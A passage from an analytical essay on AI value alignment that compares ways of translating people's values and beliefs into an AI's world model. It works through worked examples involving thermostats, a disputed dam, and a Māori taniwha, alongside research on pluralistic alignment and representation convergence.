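People rarely write down their causal models, so an AI may have to infer them from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers values this way, by assuming that a person is trying to maximise some reward and working out which reward would best explain their actions. The usual version also assumes that the person understands the situation correctly. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of somebody standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes that this person knows about bike lanes may conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

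Rane and colleagues therefore infer the reward R and the person's simplified picture of the situation, T̃, at the same time. Given the observed path ζ, Bayes' rule makes the probability of each combination proportional to

Pr(ζ | R, T̃) × Pr(R, T̃).

The experiment used small mazes, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks, some of which had notches that a person could walk through. Some simulated walkers didn't notice the notches and treated every block as solid. In the hardest case, a walker preferred the pink goal but could see a way to it in only one of three mazes, and went to the yellow goal in the other two. A program that estimated only rewards inferred with confidence that this walker preferred yellow. The program that also estimated whether the walker noticed the notches correctly inferred a preference for pink.

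Of the 100 human participants, 70% also got this case right, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. Across the four cases, people's judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint program and 0.76 with the other. Four cases are too few to show much, but the experiment suggests that people allow for what others may have failed to notice.

Rane and colleagues also bound how much an AI can lose by ignoring a person's picture of the situation. The bound is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ measures how much the person cares about later rewards. This factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the potential loss is much greater for people who plan far ahead.

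The mazes were a favourable case, because the researchers knew there were only two possibilities: the walker noticed notches or didn't. They accept that such a simple list would be inadequate in the real world. The inference also needed varied evidence. A walker who goes to the yellow goal when notched blocks surround the pink one may prefer yellow or may not have seen the way in. Only the maze with an open path to the pink goal shows which is true, and only if the walker's preferences are the same in every maze.

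More observations don't always help. Suppose someone chooses the option x with the highest expected utility, where the utility u(x, s) can depend on the state of the world s. For any other probabilities q that give every state some chance,

Σ p(s) u(x, s) = Σ q(s) [p(s)/q(s)] u(x, s).

The right-hand side is the expected utility of a person who has beliefs q and whose utility for each state is the original utility multiplied by p(s)/q(s). Both people always make the same choices. For example, someone may avoid a road because they think there is a 20% chance of a crash that they rate at −10, or a 10% chance of one that they rate at −20. Savage's framework avoids this ambiguity by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. That assumption is often false. An umbrella, for example, is worth more in the rain.

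Later systems infer hidden preference variables from large sets of comparisons and ratings, but the ambiguity remains. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of attempts to make language models reflect people's disagreements, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that a variable can predict people's choices well without corresponding to any stable value or social group. They recommend checking whether the variable persists when the data is resampled, works on new questions, and predicts choices better than a handful of earlier answers would. These checks can show that a variable is reliable, but to find out whether it represents a belief or a value, the designers also need to ask people what they expect to happen.

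### Separate value models in practice

Developers often train language models on a single reward. They ask people to compare pairs of responses, fit a reward model that gives each response a score, and train the language model to produce responses with high scores. A common formula for the chance that people prefer response A to response B is

1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Suppose 60 people always prefer A and 40 always prefer B. The formula fits the combined data best when A's score is 0.41 higher than B's. The reward model then represents a mild preference for A, which nobody has. A language model that maximises this reward will give everyone A.

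In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues formalized this kind of problem as an impossibility result for alignment with a single reward when people's preferences are diverse. They proposed learning several preference models from the data and training the language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Separate rewards fix the example above if the AI knows who is asking and can give each person a different response. When everyone has to live with the same dam or highway, separate rewards let the AI keep track of the disagreement, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh one group against another.

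Most of these systems also do only part of a per-person translation. A preference model predicts which response a group will choose but does not represent what the group believes about the world. Two groups may rate a response about a highway differently because they value the swamp differently or because they expect different numbers of crashes. If new evidence about crashes appears, the AI can't determine whose ratings should change.

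Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims for a system: covering the range of views that people support, following a specified perspective (steering), and giving answers in the same proportions as a population does. Steering is the closest to translating each person's values separately. Of the 70 works they survey, 29 test at least one of these aims against a definite human population. Several test more than one combination of aim and population, so there are 38 combinations in all, of which 18 involve matching proportions, 16 steering and 4 covering the range of views. The populations in the steering work are countries or demographic groups. Wu and Bodhwani treat fitting a system to one individual as a neighbouring field.

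Steering a model does not always improve its answers. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring how far the model's answers are from the group's real answers before and after steering. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy, and the model supports it 50% of the time without steering and 95% of the time when the prompt names the group. Steering has widened the gap from 10 percentage points to 35 by producing a caricature of the group. A good test should therefore include questions on which groups agree, because a stereotyping model will give different answers for them.

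Averages can hide errors of this kind. In one of Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical examples, 80% of one group and 20% of another choose an option, and the model reverses the two percentages. If the groups are the same size, the model's overall figure matches the people's at 50%, even though it is wrong about both groups. In another example, a group's answers split 70%, 20% and 10%, while the model's split 70%, 30% and 0%. The proportions are close, but the model never gives the answer that 10% of the group chose.

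Each division into smaller groups leaves fewer respondents per group and requires more guesswork, although smaller groups would seem to be the remedy, and individuals the best of all. Dividing people up also affects their influence. If a system gives every group equal weight, splitting one group in two doubles the weight of its members' views even if those views stay the same.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, tested whether examples that no human has labelled can steer a model. For each group, such as the people of a country or the supporters of a US party, a search program started with random answers to a set of questions, then changed them to make each answer as predictable as possible from the others, as judged by a language model. The researchers put these examples in a prompt and asked the model new questions. On questions from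 national opinion surveys, the model matched the group's most common answer 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples had the real answers. On questions about US politics, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%.

Consistency among the examples mattered more than accuracy. When the researchers made the labels less consistent but kept their overall accuracy the same, performance on both surveys fell by about eight percentage points. This means the method needs few resources, but it also calls for caution with real people, whose views are often inconsistent. A program that looks for consistent answers may discard the unusual combinations of views that make someone differ from their group.

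The method helped a lot for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria, Russia or US Independents, and made the results for Brazil worse. Mahbub and colleagues link the weak results to groups that are scarce in the model's training data. Independents may be difficult for another reason, since they have less of a common position. The scoring also uses each group's most common answer, so a model could get full marks and still be wrong about everyone in the group who answered differently.

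For the groups the model knew least about, Mahbub and colleagues collected human answers to the questions on which the model was least certain. These answers helped substantially more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions. Designers who can ask each person only a few questions could follow the same rule, but they should ask about predictions as well as preferences. Bill's scruple, for example, makes him set the dial as a feedback theorist would, so a value model trained only on his preferred settings would go wrong once somebody installed a heater whose dial actually works like a valve. After learning how the new dial worked, the feedback theorist would turn it up on a cold evening, but Bill would still think he shouldn't.

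## Using the AI's own world model for everyone

Translating each person's values separately requires a map for each person, and the designers have to test every map. They could avoid most of this work by stating everyone's values directly in the variables of the AI's model. There would then be one ontology, and nobody would have to merge human models or wait for people to agree.

### Shared variables and shared beliefs

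Two different proposals fit this description. In one, the AI's variables serve only as a common language. Each person i gets a value function Vᵢ on the AI's states but keeps their own probabilities Pᵢ. In the other, the AI's probabilities P replace everybody's as well. If wᵢ is the weight of person i, the group's score for an action a is

- shared variables only: the sum of wᵢ × E[Vᵢ | do(a)], with each expected value computed from Pᵢ
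- shared variables and beliefs: the same sum, with every expected value computed from P

The first proposal does little to help the two farmers who are each 90% sure that a dam would send the water toward his own farm. They already share a variable for the water's direction but disagree about its value, so the theorems of Hylland and Zeckhauser and of Mongin still apply. The proposal may also be hard to carry out. If the AI represents the valley as water pressures in ten thousand blocks of rock, neither farmer has a probability for most of those pressures. The AI is the obvious source for the missing probabilities, so the first proposal tends to turn into the second.

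The second proposal removes the disagreement that causes the impossibility. With one probability distribution, Harsanyi's weighted sum can be used again, though the designers still have to choose the weights. The group then prefers any option that everyone would prefer if they all held the AI's beliefs. The AI also has a single causal model, so nobody has to vote on which causal arrows to include, and it can learn from new evidence by Bayes' rule without averaging anything.

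The drawback is that the AI can overrule a choice that everybody favours. It will dig the channels although both farmers want the dam. That may not matter much, because their agreement was spurious. But the AI will also overrule people who agree about the facts. Suppose the farmers could sink a borehole. Each gains 1 if the water is fresh and loses 2 if it is salty, and both put the chance of fresh water at 95%. Each then expects 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, which beats the 0.6 from the channels. The AI puts the chance at 50%, expects 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 for each of them, and refuses. The no-betting test can't justify this refusal, because the farmers' shared belief supports both their preferences, so the only defence is that the AI knows better.

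Sharing evidence will often resolve the disagreement. If the AI has seen the results of drilling in the next valley, it can show them to the farmers, who may change their minds. If they still don't believe the forecast, Demski argues, an AI can make plans its user doesn't trust even if it has the user's values exactly right. An AI that started from the user's own prior beliefs would come to rely on the forecast if those beliefs and the evidence together supported it, so in principle it loses nothing by starting there. The usual objection is that people's actual beliefs are full of mistakes. Demski proposes using the priors that people would endorse on reflection, but this brings back some of the difficulties of hypothetical deliberation.

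Replacing everyone's beliefs with the AI's also treats every disagreement about facts as a human error. Some are errors, such as the valve theory of the thermostat, which timing the furnace disproves. But a farmer who has watched the valley flood for forty years may give a probability that looks odd because he knows something the AI doesn't. The AI could learn from his estimate by treating it as evidence, but it loses that knowledge if it simply substitutes its own figure. And when the Ngāti Naho and the road engineers disagree about a taniwha, they aren't giving more and less accurate estimates of the same quantity.

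### Learning values in the person's terms or in the AI's

An AI that learns values by watching people can look for a utility function defined over the person's ontology or over the AI's. Suppose someone believes the valve theory and has none of Bill's scruples about it. She comes home to a house at 60°F, wants it at 68, and turns the dial to 85.

Suppose the AI looks for a utility function defined over its own ontology and assumes she plans with the AI's model. Someone who knew that the higher setting wouldn't get the house to 68 any sooner, but chose it anyway, would presumably want a very hot house, so the AI heats the house to 85. Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes the same mistake about the person standing in the bike lane.

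The designers could add a model of her mistakes, but it would have to predict when she turns the dial up, how far, and when she turns it down again. It could hardly do that without the valve equation, so the designers would have rebuilt her world model and saved no work. If they left her ontology out of the model of mistakes, the AI would learn the wrong values. This is a serious argument against skipping the human model, at least when the AI learns from behaviour.

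The alternative is to infer her ontology, her values and her way of planning together. The AI could then do several things with the result:

- It could imitate her, in which case it turns the dial to 85 as she would.
- It could search for the plan that looks best according to her model. This uses the AI's ability to search but not its ability to predict, so it would promise a warm house in 32 minutes and deliver one in 40.
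- It could predict with its own model and score the results with her values through a map φ. It would then ignore the dial trick and switch the heating on 40 minutes before she gets home.

The third option is the most useful and by far the most demanding. An AI that searches widely for high scores will tend to find states where φ gives a high score by mistake, so the map has to be reliable even for plans that nobody has thought of. *REPL's and ELK*, which discusses how to find out what a machine knows, reaches the same formula in a few lines, then notes that it hasn't yet stated what properties the map should have.

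Asking people to rate outcomes described in the AI's terms doesn't avoid the problem, because people read the descriptions through their own models. When the valve theorist rates "dial at 85, furnace on for 40 minutes", she imagines a furnace running hard. She translates the description into her own model, and the designers can't check her translation without finding out what that model is.

### Values with no counterpart in the AI's model

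Suppose a member of the Ngāti Naho gives a value of 3 to keeping the lair of the taniwha Karutahi intact and 1 to a faster road. The choice is between a straight road through the lair and a slower detour. The straight road would leave 90% of the swamp undisturbed. The AI's model has a variable for the swamp but none for Karutahi.

| How the AI treats the lair | Straight road | Detour |
|---|---|---|
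| As she values it | 1 | 3 |
| Drops it | 1 | 0 |
| Replaces it with the undisturbed share of the swamp | 2.7 + 1 = 3.7 | 3 |

The case for dropping the variable is that the AI can't help or harm something that doesn't exist, while the detour would take up other people's time. But dropping it changes someone's values, even if the designers only meant to correct a fact. A woman who opposed the straight road now counts as supporting it. The effect is worse if the designers also rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. A faster road that was worth a quarter of her scale is then worth all of it, so she counts as wanting it four times as much as before. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) makes the general point that changing your ontology usually changes your values, because you can't prioritise civil rights if you don't think they exist.

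They may not be correcting a factual error. A variable can be missing from the AI's model because the AI had little data about it, or because the model divides things up differently, as with the psychologists who see depression as a set of linked symptoms.

Mapping the variable to its nearest counterpart keeps her objection in the calculation, which is sometimes good enough. In the real dispute, protecting the place allowed the two sides to settle. But in the table, the substitute reverses her preference, as dropping the variable did. It gives a swamp that is 90% undisturbed 90% of the value, while in her own model a road through the lair destroys that value. The mistake is also hard to notice, because the resulting 3.7 looks like any other score.

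The nearest counterpart is also unclear. It could be the physical state of the swamp or the community's say over what happens there. If the AI protected only the physical state, engineers could build beside the swamp without asking anyone. Protecting the community's say could allow a road straight through the swamp if the community agreed. De Blanc's method would pick whichever variable behaves most like hers in predictions, but that similarity doesn't show what she cares about.

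The remaining treatment is to ask what she would value if she learned that the variable wasn't there. People already go through this when they lose a religion, or find out that an illness they feared was never a single thing, and work out what still matters to them. Demski thinks designers shouldn't impose a general rule, because people have their own preferences about how to handle a missing variable. The AI should learn which ways of dealing with such losses people endorse, which may differ from how they first react. For example, someone who stops caring about honesty in the week after losing their faith may not want an AI to infer their values from that week.

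This seems the best of the three, but it also has problems. Someone who is sure that Karutahi exists may find the question meaningless or insulting. If the AI has to persuade her first, it is trying to change her beliefs about the sacred so that its calculation works. If it predicts her answer instead, it uses a model that has no variable for Karutahi. Her preferences about how to proceed may also depend on the missing variable. For example, a person who keeps promises for her ancestors' sake might want to consult them about any doubts.

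The designers can ask her a question she can answer, such as whether an undisturbed swamp or a right of veto would meet her concern. Until she answers, the map should return no match, and the AI should avoid doing anything to the lair that it couldn't undo. This gives anyone with an unmatched variable some power to block changes, so a group would need to limit that power, for example by reserving it for changes that are hard to reverse.

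### When the AI's model changes

An AI's ontology will change as it keeps learning. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes coming to believe that one particular thing exists, such as a dog called Fido, from ceasing to believe in a whole class of things, such as dogs. The second kind of change is the dangerous one, because designers might carefully specify a goal about human beings and the AI might later stop dividing up the world in a way that includes them. The essay predicts that everyday concepts will be fairly stable even in very advanced systems, but that theoretical concepts will change a lot. Since the ancient Greeks, people have replaced their fundamental physics several times but have changed their concept of a dog much less.

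A value function Vᵢ takes the AI's states as its input, so it stops making sense when those states change. This target needs no φ at the beginning, but it needs one after every major update. If the designers translate each version's values from the previous version's, errors can build up. For example, if each update preserves 98% of what people meant and the losses compound, only about two thirds is left after 20 updates. The designers could avoid this build-up by translating each time from a record of each person's values in that person's own terms. If the values were only ever recorded in the AI's terms, the designers would have to survey everybody again to start afresh.

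Another option is to freeze the original ontology for judging outcomes and let the AI use any model for prediction. This keeps the value functions meaningful, but the AI then needs a map from its new model to the frozen ontology, which is the same problem again. Freezing the predictive model as well would remove the need for a map, but it would also prevent the AI from learning any new concepts.

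Some recent research suggests that repeated transfer may at least come to require less work. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity inside a language model into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature according to the text that activates it, and they normally have to repeat the whole process for every model. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary of features for four models from different families. They then froze it and attached other models by training only the parts that connect each model to the features. When they trained the dictionary without one of the original four and attached that model later, the frozen dictionary reconstructed its activity about 98% as well as a dictionary made for that model alone. For a model with a substantially different architecture, the figure was 97%.

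If a value refers to a labelled feature, designers could perhaps carry it over to the next model in this way. But the models had only one or two billion parameters, the training text was in English, and most of the features lacked a clear label. Models also differed in how strongly a shared feature influenced their output, with a correlation between models of about 0.48. A feature labelled "harm" could therefore survive an update while its role in the AI's decisions changed. None of the attached models was a much more capable successor, the kind of model most likely to have new concepts.

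### Do AI models converge on the same features?

If all capable AIs ended up with roughly the same ontology, it would matter less whose AI a group used, and values would carry over more easily. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks are moving towards a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text.

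Their main evidence came from 1,024 images with captions. A vision model finds the ten images most similar to each image, and a language model finds the ten captions most similar to each caption. The score is the share of neighbours the two lists have in common. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one pair of models, but only 0.008 when the search covered 15 million items. With so many items available, the vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, while the language model matches it with others of the same make. The paper concludes that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

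Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity between models rise with model size even when the models are not becoming more alike. Larger models represent each item with more numbers, which raises some scores even for unrelated data. They also have more layers, so a search for the best-matching pair of layers is more likely to find a high score by chance. The researchers corrected for both effects by shuffling which items were matched across models and counting only similarity above the shuffled level. Agreement about which items are near each other remained, but the apparent convergence of the overall arrangement mostly disappeared, and so did agreement about the distances between neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that these measures differ in what they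 compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

In the newest analysis, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) report that applying the correction to the best-matching layers can remove a real trend. When they chose the layers in advance, the trend for the overall arrangement kept its direction. They also attribute at least part of the drop on larger data sets to the fixed number of neighbours, because the ten nearest of 15 million items lie much closer than the ten nearest of a thousand. Models pretty clearly share broad categories, but how much more they share is unsettled.

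A high similarity score also doesn't show that models have discovered the same facts. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 reasoning problems and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. Similarity averaged 0.897 on problems that most models got wrong and 0.830 on problems that most got right, although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. Untrained models with random settings scored 0.864 against each other, while trained ones scored 0.612, so much of the similarity may come from how engineers build the models.

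For value transfer, it matters more whether the models converge with people. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 language models on 1,049 items from 1970s psychology experiments in which people had judged how well items such as "chair" fit categories such as furniture. The researchers grouped the items by how close together each model placed them and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. But for most models, the correlation with people's judgements of how typical an item was stayed below 0.2. A model may therefore group birds together without representing a robin as a much better example than a bat. Size didn't help much, since one of the best results, 0.60, came from a model with only 340 million parameters. The study needed access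 to the models' internals, so it left out closed systems such as GPT-5 and Claude.

Concepts such as birds and furniture should be among the easiest to translate into an AI's terms. Wentworth's work on natural latents assumes that the world's structure pushes different minds towards the same concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he considers what would follow if it didn't, a possibility he puts at about 10–20%. If human concepts had no faithful translation into the AI's terms, even an instruction to do what people mean would fail. One commenter on the essay expects AIs to share concepts that serve purely to predict nature, such as electrons, but far fewer of those that depend on the thinker's own makeup, such as "easy to understand" or human values. Another replies that an AI that predicts people's behaviour needs some representation of their values, because values help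 to explain what people do. Both may be right, since an AI could represent human values accurately as facts about people without basing its own categories on them.

### Whose categories the models reflect

AI models learn from text and images that people made, and some people made far more than others. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rare knowledge, argues that this gives language models a Western-centric internal world model. For example, models rank American holidays accurately but do much worse on those of Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. They also often confuse the histories of distinct indigenous peoples. These errors are mostly evidence of missing knowledge, though, and a model can lack facts about a festival and still have a suitable category for it.

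Studies of language use address the question of categories more directly. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors that models produce by default, when the prompt mentions no culture, with those they produce for particular countries. The default metaphors leaned American for some concepts but not for others. For death, they were closer to the American metaphors than to the Chinese or Indian ones. For family there was no significant difference, and for success they were closer to the Japanese metaphors than to the American ones.

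*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) looked at words like "this" and "that", whose use depends on where the speaker and listener are. Chinese speakers switched easily between their own perspective and someone else's, but English speakers found this harder. The models answered in nearly the same way in both languages. In four conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the tracked answer 64%, 58%, 40% and 38% of the time in English, and 68%, 62%, 40% and 44% in Chinese. The overall pattern was closer to English usage.

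*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found that only 540 of the two million features in a small Llama model were specific to particular languages. We can't tell from this count whether all speakers share most of the model's concepts or the model uses English concepts in place of other people's.

The tests may also lean Western. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) placed models on a map of the world's values and found a Western lean in systems from American, European and Chinese developers, including Chinese models trained heavily on Chinese text. The paper attributes this lean mainly to the test, which consists of ten survey questions in English, rather than to the models. The test also measures only values, so a model could match a population's survey answers while lacking the variables behind them.

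### Neutrality and predictive accuracy

Better training data may not produce a neutral ontology, because a neutral ontology may not exist. Haghighi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Ontologies in Design*, asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree and got a single trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. When they said they were from Iran, or asked in Persian, the tree was much the same. A botanist might have included the fungi that exchange nutrients with the roots, and a spiritual healer might have imagined trees giving each other gifts. Drawing any of these pictures requires deciding where a tree ends and what it is connected to.

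Haghighi and colleagues use the term "ontological harm" for the long-term damage that systems do by narrowing what people can imagine or talk about. They found that other ways of seeing things remained relatively hidden even when the training data contained them, so more data might not help. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot and Bard, all now old, and present the tests as a thought experiment, not a representative survey.

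One argument for using the AI's world model for everyone is that some models predict better than others, and everybody has a reason to want good predictions. *What's a good ontology?* names accuracy and simplicity as the things one might want from a model of the world. People with different ontologies can check accuracy together if they agree on what to observe. Suppose a farmer gives a 90% chance of flooding each spring, the AI gives 70%, and the valley floods in seven years out of ten. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a flood, 0 for no flood), so lower scores are better. The farmer's average score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and the AI's is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. With a long enough record, the farmer has a good reason to use the AI's probability of a flood, whatever his view of nature.

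This works for the AI's probabilities, but it does much less to justify the AI's list of variables. Models with different latent variables can make equally good predictions, so we may not be able to choose between them by accuracy. Somebody also has to decide which predictions to score. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of chess. Nobody would come up with the concept of a pawn by trying to predict how small pieces of wood move. People have the concept because they play the game. Marriage and property are arguably similar, and a model could predict every movement of the people involved without having a variable for either.

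The predictive standard can also produce false matches. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models may come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. It warns that without a stronger test of what a representation is about, researchers can mistake a chance correlation for a real one. Designers could make the same mistake with a feature that tracks people's use of the word "dignity".

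If accuracy is a reason to use the AI's forecasts but not its categories, people could supply the categories and the AI the forecasts. *Constituting What Counts* proposes something close to this. It argues that trustworthy AI depends on a meeting point between the human's picture of the world and the machine's, rather than on a model learning the right ontology. People decide which lasting things a situation contains, and the machine infers the events and processes that involve them. People have this role because they are accountable and live with the results, whether or not a machine could also do it. For the highway, the AI would forecast crashes, flooding and damage to the swamp for each route, and the Ngāti Naho would say what else was there to be harmed. The designers would still need a map between the people's categories and the AI's forecasts, so they would be translating values again,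 but they could use one set of forecasts for everybody.

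## One decision worked through with each of the four targets

Take the two farmers again, each 90% sure that a dam would send the valley's water to his own side. They now have a third option, which is to build nothing and live on the trickle that already reaches them. This is worth 0.3 to each. They also have a neighbour, a villager who cares about only one thing, that the guardian spirit of the spring is undisturbed. In her model, the dam and the channels would both disturb it. Judging by their own beliefs, the three expect this from each option:

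| Option | Eastern farmer | Western farmer | Villager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Channels | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| No works | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

Everyone has a weight of 1, so an undisturbed spirit counts for as much as a farmer getting all the water instead of none. This is a big assumption, and changing it changes some of the results.

The AI's model has a variable for the flow of water at the spring but none for a spirit. The designers can leave the spirit out, or they can use natural flow as a stand-in, which scores 1 if the spring flows at its natural rate and 0 if it doesn't. The group's totals are then as follows:

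| Target | Probabilities | The spirit | Dam | Channels | No works | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-person translation | Each person's own | Natural flow | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Dam |
| Per-person translation | The AI's | Natural flow | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | No works |
| The AI's own model | The AI's | Left out | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Channels |
| The AI's own model | The AI's | Natural flow | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | No works |
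| Merged model | Pooled | Left out | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Channels |
| Merged model | Pooled | Kept in full | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | No works |
| Deliberated model | Agreed at 0.5 | Unsettled | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.6 | Channels or no works |

Each person's wishes stay the same in every row, but each of the three options wins in at least one. The dam wins when the AI keeps the farmers' own probabilities. When it uses one set of probabilities, the channels win if it leaves out the spirit, and the option of no works wins if it counts any change at the spring as a total loss to the villager. The target alone doesn't determine the winner, since per-person translation, the AI's own model and the merged model each appear with two different winners.

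### Where the dam's 1.8 comes from

The dam scores 1.0 under any single set of probabilities, and reaches 1.8 only when the AI computes each farmer's gain from that farmer's own beliefs. Each farmer expects to gain 0.9 and expects the other to gain 0.1, so neither expects a total above 1.0. The 1.8 comes from adding the two 0.9s, which are taken from forecasts that can't both be right.

However, only this row of the table ranks the dam above the channels, as both farmers do before any discussion. The villager is indifferent between the two because either would disturb the spirit.

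The dam's win also depends on how sure the farmers are. If each gives a probability of c that the water will come his way, the dam scores 2c and beats no works only if c is above 0.8. If both are really 75% sure, the dam scores 1.5 and loses to no works, so they have a reason to claim 90%. Under a single set of probabilities, this lie has no effect. The farmers could still overstate their gain from the channels, which would beat no works if each claimed more than 0.8.

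If the designers keep everyone's own probabilities and leave the spirit out, the totals are 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6, and the dam wins again. The translation of the spirit matters a great deal once the AI uses one set of probabilities, but someone who tested only this version of the system might conclude that it doesn't matter.

### What happens to the villager's wish

The channels give the farmers 0.6 more in total than no works does. With one set of probabilities, no works therefore wins only if an undisturbed spring adds more than 0.6 to the total. The stand-in adds 1. Leaving out the spirit adds nothing, because the villager then has the same score for every option. Her weight therefore has no effect, but a developer could still truthfully report that all three people had equal weight.

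The row for per-person translation with the AI's probabilities has the same figures as the row for the AI's own model with natural flow, though the two rows have different targets. Of the two, only per-person translation requires the designers to check the stand-in against the villager's own model, and that check starts to matter when somebody proposes a new option.

Suppose an engineer, or the AI itself, suggests digging the channels and adding a pump that keeps the spring flowing at exactly its natural rate. The pump lowers each farmer's score by 0.1, to 0.5. The stand-in, natural flow, gives the villager 1, for a total of 2.0, which is higher than any total in the table. But if she thinks the digging itself disturbs the spirit, her true score is 0 and the total is 1.0. Natural flow would then give the wrong score for this fourth option, even though it matched her scores perfectly on the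 original three. The designers would have to ask her about the pump plan before trusting the 2.0.

A graded stand-in, such as the share of the swamp left undisturbed, could fail even among the original three. If the AI scored the options for her by the share of natural flow that remains, the channels would beat building no works if they left more than 40% of that flow.

If the map instead returns no match and the designers hold off on both projects until the villager answers, the farmers go without the 0.6 they would have gained from the channels while the AI waits.

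### Merging the three models

Merging the farmers' probabilities leaves the dam at 1.0. The spirit is harder to merge, since only one person in three has it as a variable in their model. If the rule for merging keeps only the variables that a majority has, the spirit is removed and the channels win. The spirit stays under a rule that keeps everyone's variables, as Alrajeh and colleagues' rule does for compatible models.

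But the merged model can keep the variable and still give it no effect. If the group then votes on causal arrows, only the villager accepts the arrow from building works to disturbing the spirit, and the majority rejects it. Nothing in the merged model can then disturb the spirit, so she gets 1 under every option, and the totals are 2.2 for the channels, 2.0 for the dam and 1.6 for no works.

Suppose the rule also keeps the arrow, and the group averages its members' probabilities. The villager is certain that the channels would disturb the spirit, and the farmers, when asked, say there is no chance of it. The average is one third. Her expected score is then 2/3 under either the channels or the dam, which brings the totals to 1.87 for the channels, 1.67 for the dam and 1.6 for no works. No works, the option she wanted, comes last even though the rule kept both her variable and her arrow. It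 would rank first only if the pooled probability of disturbance exceeded 0.6.

The farmers might instead say that no option leaves a spirit undisturbed, because there is no spirit. The option of no works then scores 0.93 and still loses to the channels at 1.2. The "kept in full" row of the table applies only if the farmers abstain, so that the villager's probability is used alone, much as a panel might leave rainfall to the climatologist. Even then, the AI has to translate the merged model into its own terms, and it will need natural flow or some other stand-in to do so.

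### After a discussion

If the farmers share their evidence and converge on 0.5, both come to prefer the channels (0.6 against 0.5). The totals are the same as when the AI imposes its own probabilities. The main gain from the discussion is that the AI no longer has to overrule the farmers' choice between the two projects. Both farmers prefer the channels for any shared probability between 0.4 and 0.6, but if their evidence led them to 0.8 for the east, the eastern farmer would want the dam again.

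None of this helps decide where the spirit belongs. The villager might be persuaded that it doesn't exist and still want the spring left alone. If she values that at more than 0.6, the option of no works wins. The farmers might instead come to believe in the spirit, which would put her concern in everyone's model, and they might even start to care about it themselves. If nobody changes their mind, the group has a deliberated model of the water but not of the spring, and the designers have to use another target for the spring.

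The villager has 0 with the channels, as she did with the dam. A chairperson could easily miss this, because two of the three people have just changed their minds and agreed, and a summary saying the valley now favours the channels would be accurate about the majority.

### How much the villager's weight matters

If natural flow replaces the spirit, and the villager's weight is w while each farmer's stays at 1, the no-works option scores 0.6 + w. Under one set of probabilities, the strongest alternative is the channels at 1.2, so no works scores highest when w is above 0.6. Under the farmers' own probabilities, the strongest alternative is the dam at 1.8, so w has to be above 1.2.

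| Villager's weight | One set of probabilities | Each person's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Channels | Dam |
| Between 0.6 and 1.2 | No works | Dam |
| Above 1.2 | No works | No works |

Keeping the farmers' own beliefs thus doubles the weight the villager needs, because the farmers gain influence simply by being confident of opposite things. If her weight is below 0.6, translating the spirit faithfully doesn't change the decision, since the channels win under one set of probabilities whether the AI counts her or not. Above 1.2, the choice of probabilities makes no difference. Equal weights happen to fall between these two values, where the choice of probabilities does affect the decision.

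Adding up the scores is also a choice. An AI that instead maximized the worst-off person's score would pick no works even if it used each person's own probabilities, because the dam and the channels both leave the villager with 0.

She has an obvious motive to claim a weight above 1.2, and others may suspect her of exaggerating even if she is sincere. Te Ara describes such suspicions in the dispute over the highway near Karutahi's lair and in another over a prison at Ngāwhā, where local hapū feared that the building would impede the travels of a taniwha called Takauere. Some people suggested that the objectors wanted compensation, and Māori disagreed among themselves about whether the concerns were genuine. The highway's planners made a concession to Karutahi, but Te Ara mentions none to Takauere, and the prison went ahead.

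### A spirit, a ski resort and a mine

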